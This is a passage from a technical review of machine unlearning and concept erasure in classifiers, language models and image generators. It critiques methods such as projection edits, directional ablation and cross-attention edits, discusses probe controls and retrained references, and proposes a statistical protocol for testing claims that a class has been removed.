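After relearning, PARS scored 35% lower than SAM on verbatim text and 10% lower on questions. (The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, which do not match its table.) GradDiff's verbatim score rose well above the original model's, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model some of this text as well as restoring what it had retained. A relearning score therefore combines both effects, and separating them requires a reference model that was never trained on the text.

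### Subtracting directions from fine-tuned weights

Projection edits for language models have to deal with shared directions, because a fact about one author probably uses most of the same directions as facts about other authors. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) proposes an edit that accounts for this overlap. The method starts from τ, the change that fine-tuning made to a layer's weights. It then collects the layer's inputs for the forget data and the retained data, and finds a few leading directions for each, Q_F and Q_R respectively.

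The edit subtracts a correction BQ_Fᵀ from the weights. The correction should match τ along the forget directions, do little along the retained ones, and stay small. The best choice under these three aims is

B = τQ_F((1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C = Q_FᵀQ_R measures the overlap between the two sets of directions, λ is the penalty for disturbing the retained directions, and γ is the penalty for size. In practice, the researchers start from τQ_F and take 100 optimisation steps toward this solution, without running to convergence.

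When there is one forget direction and one retained direction, with a cosine of c between them, the edit removes a fraction 1/(1 + γ + λc²) of the fine-tuned component along the forget direction. If λ = 1 and γ = 0, it removes the whole component when the directions are perpendicular, but only 55% when c = 0.9. The edit is therefore a soft projection that removes least where the forgotten and retained material overlap most. Increasing the overall strength of the edit can make up the difference, but this disturbs the retained directions more.

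The edit also doesn't remove what the model learned before fine-tuning, because it subtracts only from τ. It therefore suits invented authors, who first appear in the fine-tuning data, but not a topic that appears throughout the earlier training data.

Most of Tang and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers, where they report that membership attacks reveal about as much after the edit as after retraining. They describe their trial on a 3-billion-parameter language model as preliminary. Before editing, they also compute how separable the forget data are from the rest, and they say the method cannot handle some requests, such as deleting randomly chosen records. This check provides a useful warning, but separable directions do not guarantee that the edit will remove them.

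### Ablating directions in a language model

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) used a method closer to an exact projection. They edited the MLP layers, the parts of a language model that process each word's representation separately and play a large role in recalling facts. For each of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter or baseball, they ran the model on 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones. They factored the MLP activations into features and kept the features that were much stronger on the concept's words and that another language model judged to describe the concept.

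Each feature gives a direction f of length one, and directional ablation changes the weights to

W − δ(Wf)fᵀ.

With strength δ = 1, the edit is an exact projection. The experiments also included strengths of 4, 7 and 10, and values above 1 often worked better. A strength of 4 multiplies the component along f by −3, which reverses its sign and triples its size. A linear probe can read the reversed signal as easily as the original.

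Even the exact version edits fewer than 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B and fewer than 5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The other neurons and the attention layers can still write along the same direction.

Averaged over the 18 concepts, ablation reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 73.3% to 43.7% for Gemma and from 84.4% to 43.8% for Llama. Chance is 25%, so both models still knew a lot. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models briefly on text about each concept that left out the answers to the test questions. They give exact figures before and after relearning for five of the concepts:

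| Edit | Gemma after edit | Gemma after relearning | Llama after edit | Llama after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 48.1% | 54.1% | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Ablation and embedding edit | 40.1% | 47.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% |
| RMU | 44.8% | 58.9% | 23.0% | 67.9% |
| RMU and embedding edit | 31.8% | 51.8% | 22.7% | 44.8% |

The most striking result is for RMU on Llama. The edited model scored 23.0%, no better than chance, so on a multiple-choice test it would have seemed to have lost the knowledge. When it was given text that didn't contain the answers, its accuracy recovered to 67.9%. Some of that gain could come from better guessing based on related material, but probably not most of it.

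The ablated models' accuracy rose by only 6 to 9 points, which makes ablation look more robust, but the rise was small partly because ablation had removed less to begin with. On Gemma, the ablated model ended less than five points below the RMU model.

EMBER, the embedding edit in the table, changes the vectors that represent words and word fragments before the first layer. It factors these vectors into features and subtracts the concept's features from the vectors that carry them, at most 174 per concept. On its own, it reduced Llama's accuracy over the 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%, about as much as ablating the MLP layers. Random changes of comparable size to the same vectors reduced it only to 76.9%. So the direction of the edit matters, and an edit confined to the MLP layers leaves a usable source of the concept at the model's input.

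EMBER also subtracts more than the concept's full component. The researchers tried strengths up to 200, and erasure from Gemma kept improving quickly up to about 50. At that strength, the component has 49 times its original size and the opposite sign. This may thoroughly disrupt the model, but it is hard to call it removal. The researchers also left the output layer's word vectors unedited, because small changes there badly damaged the model's writing. Gemma's input and output vectors were originally the same, so the output layer still contains the original versions of the edited input vectors.

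Question format also affected the results here. After directional ablation, Gemma answered only 12.9% of open questions correctly, compared with 52.3% before, but it still picked the right option on 43.7% of multiple-choice questions. On a subset of eight concepts, the researchers also chose the ablation settings by how well they suppressed answers to open questions. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was 65.3% with those settings, versus 38.2% with settings chosen on multiple-choice questions.

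Suslik and colleagues scored the models' own answers, while Reisizadeh and colleagues trained new decoders on hidden layers. This difference could explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that open-ended decoding reveals more than multiple choice. A model can still select the correct answer from a list after it stops generating that answer, and its hidden layers can contain the answer even when it no longer selects it. A careful test would use both formats.

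Suslik and colleagues did not run a membership-inference attack or train decoders on the edited representations. Relearning is their main evidence about what remains in the model.

### Redirecting a word in an image generator

Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, whose weight matrices multiply a vector for each word. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) edit these matrices so that an unwanted word has the effect of a harmless one.

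The first projection finds the substitute. It takes the point c* closest to c among all combinations of some chosen safe concepts. The second projection protects the concepts that should stay. It splits c into a part that combinations of the preserved concepts can produce and a remainder p. The edit then changes the original weights W₀ to

W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)pᵀ/‖p‖².

Every preserved concept is perpendicular to p, so its output does not change. For the target c, p·c = ‖p‖², so Wc = W₀c*, which is the substitute's output.

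For example, suppose the target is at (1, 2) and the only preserved concept, which is also the safe one, is at (1, 0). Then c* = (1, 0) and p = (0, 2), and the edit is an orthogonal projection that deletes the second coordinate.

In the object experiments, however, the researchers simplified the first step by assigning each target a single substitute, such as "box" for "cassette player". If the substitute has any component along p, the change to the word vectors is invertible, so, like a soft projection, it moves the target without destroying information about which word the prompt contained.

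On ten object classes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image classifier recognised the target in 85.9% of pictures before the double projection and 0.8% afterwards. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 2.4 points on average. UCE, an earlier closed-form edit of the same kind of weights, left recognition of the target at 7.8% and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 6.7 points. For artistic styles, the double projection reduced a similar recognition score from 79.5% to 11.7%.

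Under the theorem, preserved concepts should not change at all. The small losses arise because the vectors that reach cross-attention also depend on a word's position and its neighbours. For FLUX, a newer image generator, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by editing the word embeddings directly. The target class fell from 90.6% to 1.0%, while the other classes lost only 0.6 points.

All of these figures describe images generated from ordinary prompts. The paper includes no membership-inference attack and no attempt to recover an erased concept. In Stable Diffusion, the edit changes only how the prompt's words reach the image-generating network. It leaves the layers that would draw a cassette player unchanged, so the model probably retains the ability to draw one.

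### Supplying the missing signal

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited generators can still draw a concept when something other than the prompt supplies it. Their audit uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

They gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and looked for features that responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the edit. They used the original model's values for about 30 of these features to build a fixed direction, and added it to the edited model's internal representations while it generated new scenes. They kept the prompts, weights and starting noise the same.

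The main control assigns the same values to an equal number of other features, chosen at random. A second control uses another concept's direction. These controls matter because a strong enough intervention might produce odd pictures that a detector mistakes for the target.

The experiments covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 67 combinations had enough usable pictures. With the better of two rules for choosing where to intervene, the detector found the concept in 40% of pictures on average, compared with 4% for another concept's features, 2% for random features and zero with no intervention. The concept came back under at least one rule in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 that involved objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 that involved artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

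Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, because they reused test scenes while developing the method. Fresh tests gave weaker results. After UCE had erased cats, the intervention brought them back in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. The difference was below the 20-point margin they had set for recovery. People who judged a sample of the pictures found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

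The audit also included one new test of the double-projection edit itself, after it was used to erase the English springer, a dog breed, from FLUX. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones. A gap of three pictures could easily be chance, so the audit does not show whether the double projection removed the concept.

When the intervention works, the audit shows that the edited network can still turn the right internal signal into a cat. It does not show that the network can still produce this signal itself, because the direction comes from the original model and brings information about the concept with it. In one control, the direction made the concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it.

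That is roughly what we should expect from edits to cross-attention, which cut the link between a word and its picture. One method in the audit, ESD, has two versions: one changes only cross-attention weights, and the other changes only other weights. The concept came back in 8 of 13 cases with the first version and 5 of 13 with the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small.

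In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) test whether text-to-video models can still generate a concept after it has been erased. They freeze the edited model and search for a single artificial word vector that makes it reproduce reference clips of the concept. Every erasure method they tested left some ability to generate the concept. Methods that changed the weights resisted this recovery better than methods that only changed the input. In some videos the concept was absent from the early frames but gradually appeared later, so checking only the opening frames would have missed it.

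I think Xie and colleagues go too far in arguing that any recovery must come from information already in the frozen weights. The reference clips come from the unedited model, and the search can encode information from them in the new vector. People use the same technique to make a generator draw a particular pet or person it has never seen. Running the search on a model trained without the concept would show how much of the recovery comes from the search itself.

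## How to design a test that could support a claim of removal

Xie and colleagues' word-vector search may itself have supplied some of what it recovered. The same could be true of any attack that learns from examples of the removed concept, including a probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input.

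Networks that never trained on a class also compute features that help recognise it. In *SCOPE*, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained networks without 20 classes, then trained linear probes to tell those 20 classes apart. On four datasets of objects, faces and voices, the probes were right 68% to 98% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

A probe that reads the class refutes a claim that the class is no longer readable, even if the probe learned everything from its own labels. For a claim about training influence, the probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline.

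### Controls for probes

The most useful control is to run the same probe on retrained reference networks. In Yong and colleagues' test, a probe recognised 45% of airplanes in a retrained network and 83% after POUR-P, so only the 38-point difference is evidence about training influence. The comparison is fair only if the probe gets the same number of labels and the same amount of tuning on each network.

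To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. They trained probes to predict these tags from the representations in ELMo, an early language model. A probe can do this only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

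| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe predicted parts of speech from ELMo's representations with 97.2% accuracy, and a larger neural network did so with 97.3%. The larger network's result is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that network could have memorised most of the answers.

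This control works because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Photographs rarely repeat, so a probe trained on randomly labelled photographs should score at chance on new ones. A higher score would suggest duplicates or test images that had leaked into the training set. One shuffle can give an unusual result, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averages the results of ten shuffles.

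Photographs can also share a source, such as a video or a hospital, that helps a probe predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a language model's reasoning, where a step's position helps to predict its label. The paper shuffles labels only among steps at the same position, so a control probe can use only position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis did better than their controls. For images, an auditor could shuffle labels within each video or hospital.

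However, low selectivity is not a reason to dismiss a successful attack. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone, since the representation may also contribute. Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest this. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than probes on its second, perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

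Another control removes random directions in place of the chosen ones. Cai and colleagues tried this on a speaker-recognition network that had to forget ten voices. After their edit, a new probe recognised none of the test recordings of those voices. When they removed the same number of random directions, it recognised 89.4% of them.

Yong and colleagues found that networks edited by POUR differ from retrained ones mainly along one direction. Because similarity might be low along any single direction, they also computed it along 100 random directions and along 45 directions that separate pairs of retrained networks. For both versions of POUR, similarity along the original direction was lower than along any of these.

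Accuracy also doesn't measure how many labels a probe needed. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this with description length, the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an online version. The probe predicts each label in turn, adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability it gave the correct label, and then trains on that label.

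For example, suppose half of 10,000 pictures show automobiles, so guessing takes one bit per label. On an edited network, the probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then needs 0.2 bits for each of the rest, a total of 2,080 bits. On a retrained network, it guesses for the first 5,000, for a total of 6,000 bits. The probe might end with the same accuracy on both, but it learned the class much more easily from the edited network. *EigenNoise* (2022) prefers this measure to accuracy partly because it varies less with the random start and the probe's settings. It still depends on the type of probe, so a long description from one type does not rule out a short one from another.

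### What a retrained reference contains

A retrained reference can mislead if it leaves out the wrong data. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguished untraining from unlearning in a paper first titled *Is Your Algorithm Unlearning or Untraining?* The distinction matters when the forget set is only a sample, as when a developer collects some examples of a dangerous behaviour. Unlearning then requires a reference trained without any example of the behaviour, not just without the collected ones. Triantafillou and colleagues call a membership attack inappropriate in that case. The attack could fail on the collected examples while the model retained the behaviour from other examples, on which an attack might succeed.

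They also point out that some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so many training examples that there may be no natural subset to leave out. An image class has such a subset, but the pretraining data may also have included that class.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, studied this problem with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large collection of labelled photographs. To produce a retrained model, they returned to the pretrained checkpoint and fine-tuned it on all the CIFAR-10 classes except birds. This model never answered "bird". They then used a sparse autoencoder to select 20 features that respond to birds, and changed each feature's value h in the retrained model to

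h + 10(h₀ − h),

where h₀ is the feature's value in the original model. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer.

Jang and colleagues conclude that features from pretraining survive retraining. This is likely, since ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of bird. But their procedure copies information from a model that can recognize birds, and the factor of ten pushes values far past those in that model. If h is 0.5 and h₀ is 2, copying would give 2, but the procedure gives 15.5. They report no run with random features or another class's features, which Shi and colleagues used as controls, so we cannot tell how much of the recovery came from the size of the change.

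One of the methods Jang and colleagues tested resets some layers and then retrains them. The resulting model's accuracy on birds stayed at 0% wherever they intervened, which they count as deletion. The reset layers may instead have learned to represent images differently, so that values from the original model no longer had the same effect. A new probe on the reset network could help distinguish these explanations.

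Pretraining also affects Yong and colleagues' references. Their CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The probe's 45% accuracy on airplanes may partly reflect features learned from CIFAR-100, and it might be lower for a network trained from random weights.

A retrained network can also have features that the original never had. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this for a small model that can use either of two clues. The first clue predicts the label throughout the data, while the second predicts it in the retained data but predicts the wrong label in the forget set. The inputs are scaled so that the second clue's effects in the two sets cancel, and the full model therefore learns only the first. A model retrained without the forget set comes to rely almost entirely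 on the second clue, however small the forget set was. A projection only removes directions, so no projection of the full model's features could match those of the retrained model.

An edited network can differ from a retrained one without retaining information about the deleted data. Dolgova and colleagues separately measure which of the retrained network's features the edited network lacks and which extra features it has. Only the extra features could be traces of the deleted data, and even they might just be damage from the edit.

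Two networks with identical scores can differ after one step of training the last layer if their representations have different dot products. A step on an example x changes the scores for another example x′ in proportion to φ(x)·φ(x′), the dot product of the two examples' representations. This is a reason to test relearning even when an edited network's outputs match a retrained one's.

The order of training matters too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers two linear models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders, which leaves them with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If the forget set is one example x of length one and the step size is 0.05, each step multiplies the gap between the two models along x by 1.1. After 50 steps, the gap is about 117 times as large.

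The two models cannot both end up near the same retrained model. Giving each its own reference would not help in a long run, because the gap between the models eventually exceeds any fixed difference between their references.

Yu and colleagues found similar effects in five language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets, but moved the dataset they would later unlearn, which contained refusals of unsafe requests, between first and last place. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the model forgot refusals most slowly when it had learned them last.

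One paper concludes that a method cannot match retraining if it uses only gradients from the forget set and ignores the training history. The result does not cover methods that use retained data, and a closed-form projection such as POUR-P is not gradient ascent. Even so, anyone building a reference for a model trained in stages should repeat the same stages in the same order.

### A rule calibrated on ten retrained networks

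Yong and colleagues' ten retrained networks also differ from one another because of their random seeds. Their rule uses this variation to decide when an edited network is unusual:

1. Choose a measurement, such as the similarity of two networks' representations of the forget class, and compute it for pairs of the retrained networks.
2. Resample the ten networks at random, with repeats allowed, and use the pairs to build an interval of normal values. Do this 10,000 times.
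3. Record how often the edited network's value falls outside the interval.
4. Report "detected" if this happens at least 95% of the time, "no signature" if it happens at most 5% of the time, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

As a check, they applied the rule to another retrained network they had kept out of the calibration. The rule returned "no signature" on five of six measurements and "inconclusive" on the sixth, where the network fell outside the interval 18% of the time. It detected POUR-P on four measurements and was inconclusive on two that concerned the retained data. It detected the other six edited networks on all six measurements.

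The rule is one-sided by design. A "detected" result is evidence that the network differs from retrained ones on that measurement, but the rule does not certify forgetting when it returns "no signature". A detected difference also does not mean that the class is still in the network, because an edit that hid the class better than retraining does would also put the measurement outside the interval.

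The 10,000 resamples all reuse the same ten networks, so they add no information about unusual retrained networks missing from those ten. One extra network is too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if ten held-out networks all passed, the true rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Retraining the ten networks took just under one hour on a single A100 GPU, so computing time does not justify skipping this step for small image classifiers. For large models, Yong and colleagues suggest repeating only the fine-tuning, starting from the released base model, when the deleted data came from that stage. This approach does not address anything the model learned in pretraining.

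### SCOPE's certificate and its containment condition

A certificate can limit how well an attack works even if nobody has tried it. Cai and colleagues prove one for SCOPE, their method for making a classifier forget K classes. Let U be the subspace spanned by the differences between the forgotten classes' mean representations, and let Q be the subspace that the edit removes. They assume that each class's representations form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. If Q contains U, projecting Q out makes the K forgotten clouds coincide, so no classifier can tell those classes apart.

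This harms the retained classes if their scores depend on the same directions. SCOPE therefore applies the projection only when the network's own scores suggest a forgotten class:

M(z) = z − g(z)P_Q z.

P_Q z is the part of the representation z that lies in Q. The gate g(z) is above one half when the highest score for a forgotten class exceeds the highest score for a retained class, and below one half otherwise. Cai and colleagues prove two bounds:

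- Deletion certificate: if the gate is always exactly 0 or 1, no classifier can tell the forgotten classes apart with balanced accuracy above 1/K + m, where m is the average share of their inputs on which the gate stays at 0.
- Leakage bound: for a gradual gate, the average squared length of what remains along U is at most κ√β, where β is the average of 1 − g(z) on forgotten inputs and κ is a constant that depends only on the unedited representations.

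With ten forgotten classes and a gate that misses 3% of their inputs, the certificate limits accuracy to 13%. The leakage bound is looser. If β is 1%, √β is 0.1, so the bound still allows a tenth of κ to remain.

Both bounds require Q to contain the true U. SCOPE estimates the class means from a sample, so Q contains the estimated differences between them but may miss a small part of the true differences. LEACE has the same problem on new data. Cai and colleagues therefore also train new probes on the edited representations.

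The gate SCOPE uses in practice is gradual and never quite reaches 1, so SCOPE acts as a soft projection. The theory then gives a limit on how much signal remains, but a probe might still amplify a weak signal.

With 20 forgotten classes from CIFAR-100, a linear probe identified the correct class 3.8% of the time after SCOPE and 99.9% of the time after POUR-P. A membership attack scored 0% after both edits, so it did not detect this 96-point difference. On a dataset of faces, the probe's accuracy after SCOPE was 0.7%. Guessing would average 5%, so a score this far below it needs an explanation before anyone treats it as evidence of perfect deletion.

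The certificate guarantees nothing when only one class is projected out. A single class has no differences between means, so U contains only the zero vector, and the limit 1/K is 100%. The certificate also never covers whether a probe can tell forgotten classes from retained ones. Cai and colleagues test that with a probe trained on all the classes, and anyone who projects out a single class has to do the same.

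### A protocol for one projected class

The following protocol combines the tests and controls described so far, and is not an established standard. It applies to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, in which an editor has projected out "automobile" just before the last layer.

1. Write down the claim, the layer and the adversary before testing. For example: "From the 512 numbers that enter the last layer, an attacker with 5,000 labelled automobile pictures can recognise new automobiles at most five percentage points more often than in a network retrained without them." The claim cannot cover anybody who can read earlier layers.
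2. Train 20 original networks with different seeds and edit each one. Train 20 references without automobiles, using the same procedure and training order. If the networks start from pretrained weights, check whether the pretraining data included automobiles. If it did, limit the claim to the later training.
3. Make some edits that are known to fail, such as head distillation, which changes only the last layer, and the removal of one random direction. Run every attack on these and on the unedited networks, with enough pictures for the power calculation given earlier. Disregard the failure of any attack that cannot detect the class, or its training images, in the unedited networks.
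4. Run class-level U-LiRA and CMIA on the edited networks.
5. Train linear probes with offsets, for both the yes-or-no label and all ten classes. Then train nonlinear probes of several kinds, including a neural network, an RBF-SVM and nearest neighbours. Tune them on one set of pictures, score them on another, and repeat with shuffled labels. Report description lengths as well as accuracy.
6. Reset the output weights for "automobile" in every network, then fine-tune on 5, 50 and 500 automobile pictures. Record accuracy on automobiles and on the retained classes after the same numbers of steps.
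7. Compare every score with the references and report an interval for the difference.

The known failures in step 3 give the failure rate without removal that the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule needs.

For models that would take too much compute to retrain, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a membership test that needs no retrained reference. The test splits the forget set in half, measures the statistical dependence between the network's outputs for the two halves, and checks whether that dependence is closer to the level for known training images or for unseen ones. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.97 to 1.00 for sets of 2,000 images and 0.86 to 0.88 for sets of 400. But the test is designed for random subsets of the training data. A whole class differs from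 the comparison images in content as well as membership, so the test would need changes before it could replace step 4.

The comparison in step 7 should test for differences in both directions, since POUR-P's membership score could reveal the edit by being too low. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a similar overshoot in language models, where gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on forgotten data far above a retrained model's.

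To support the claim, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie below the claimed margin. A difference that is not statistically significant is not enough. Suppose a probe recognises 47% of automobiles in the edited networks and 45% in the references, with a standard deviation of four points in each group. With ten networks in each group, the interval runs from −1.8 to 5.8 points, which does not support a claim that the difference is below five points. With 20 in each group and the same averages and standard deviations, it runs from −0.6 to 4.6, which does. POUR-P's 38-point lead on airplanes would almost certainly fail this test.

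If the claim of removal requires every probe to pass, adding probes does not make a false claim easier to support, but choosing only the probes that passed would.

| Result | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| An attack fails on the unedited networks | No conclusion from this attack |
| The interval for a probe lies entirely above five points | The claim is false: this probe recovers more than it would after retraining |
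| The interval for a probe includes five points | Inconclusive for this probe |
| The intervals for all the probes lie below five points | With this many labels, none of the probes tried recovered over five points more from this layer than after retraining |
| A membership or relearning result differs from the references | The edited networks are distinguishable from retrained ones, whatever the probes found |

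To support the stronger claim that automobiles are unreadable at this layer, an editor would compare against a constant guess instead of the retrained references.
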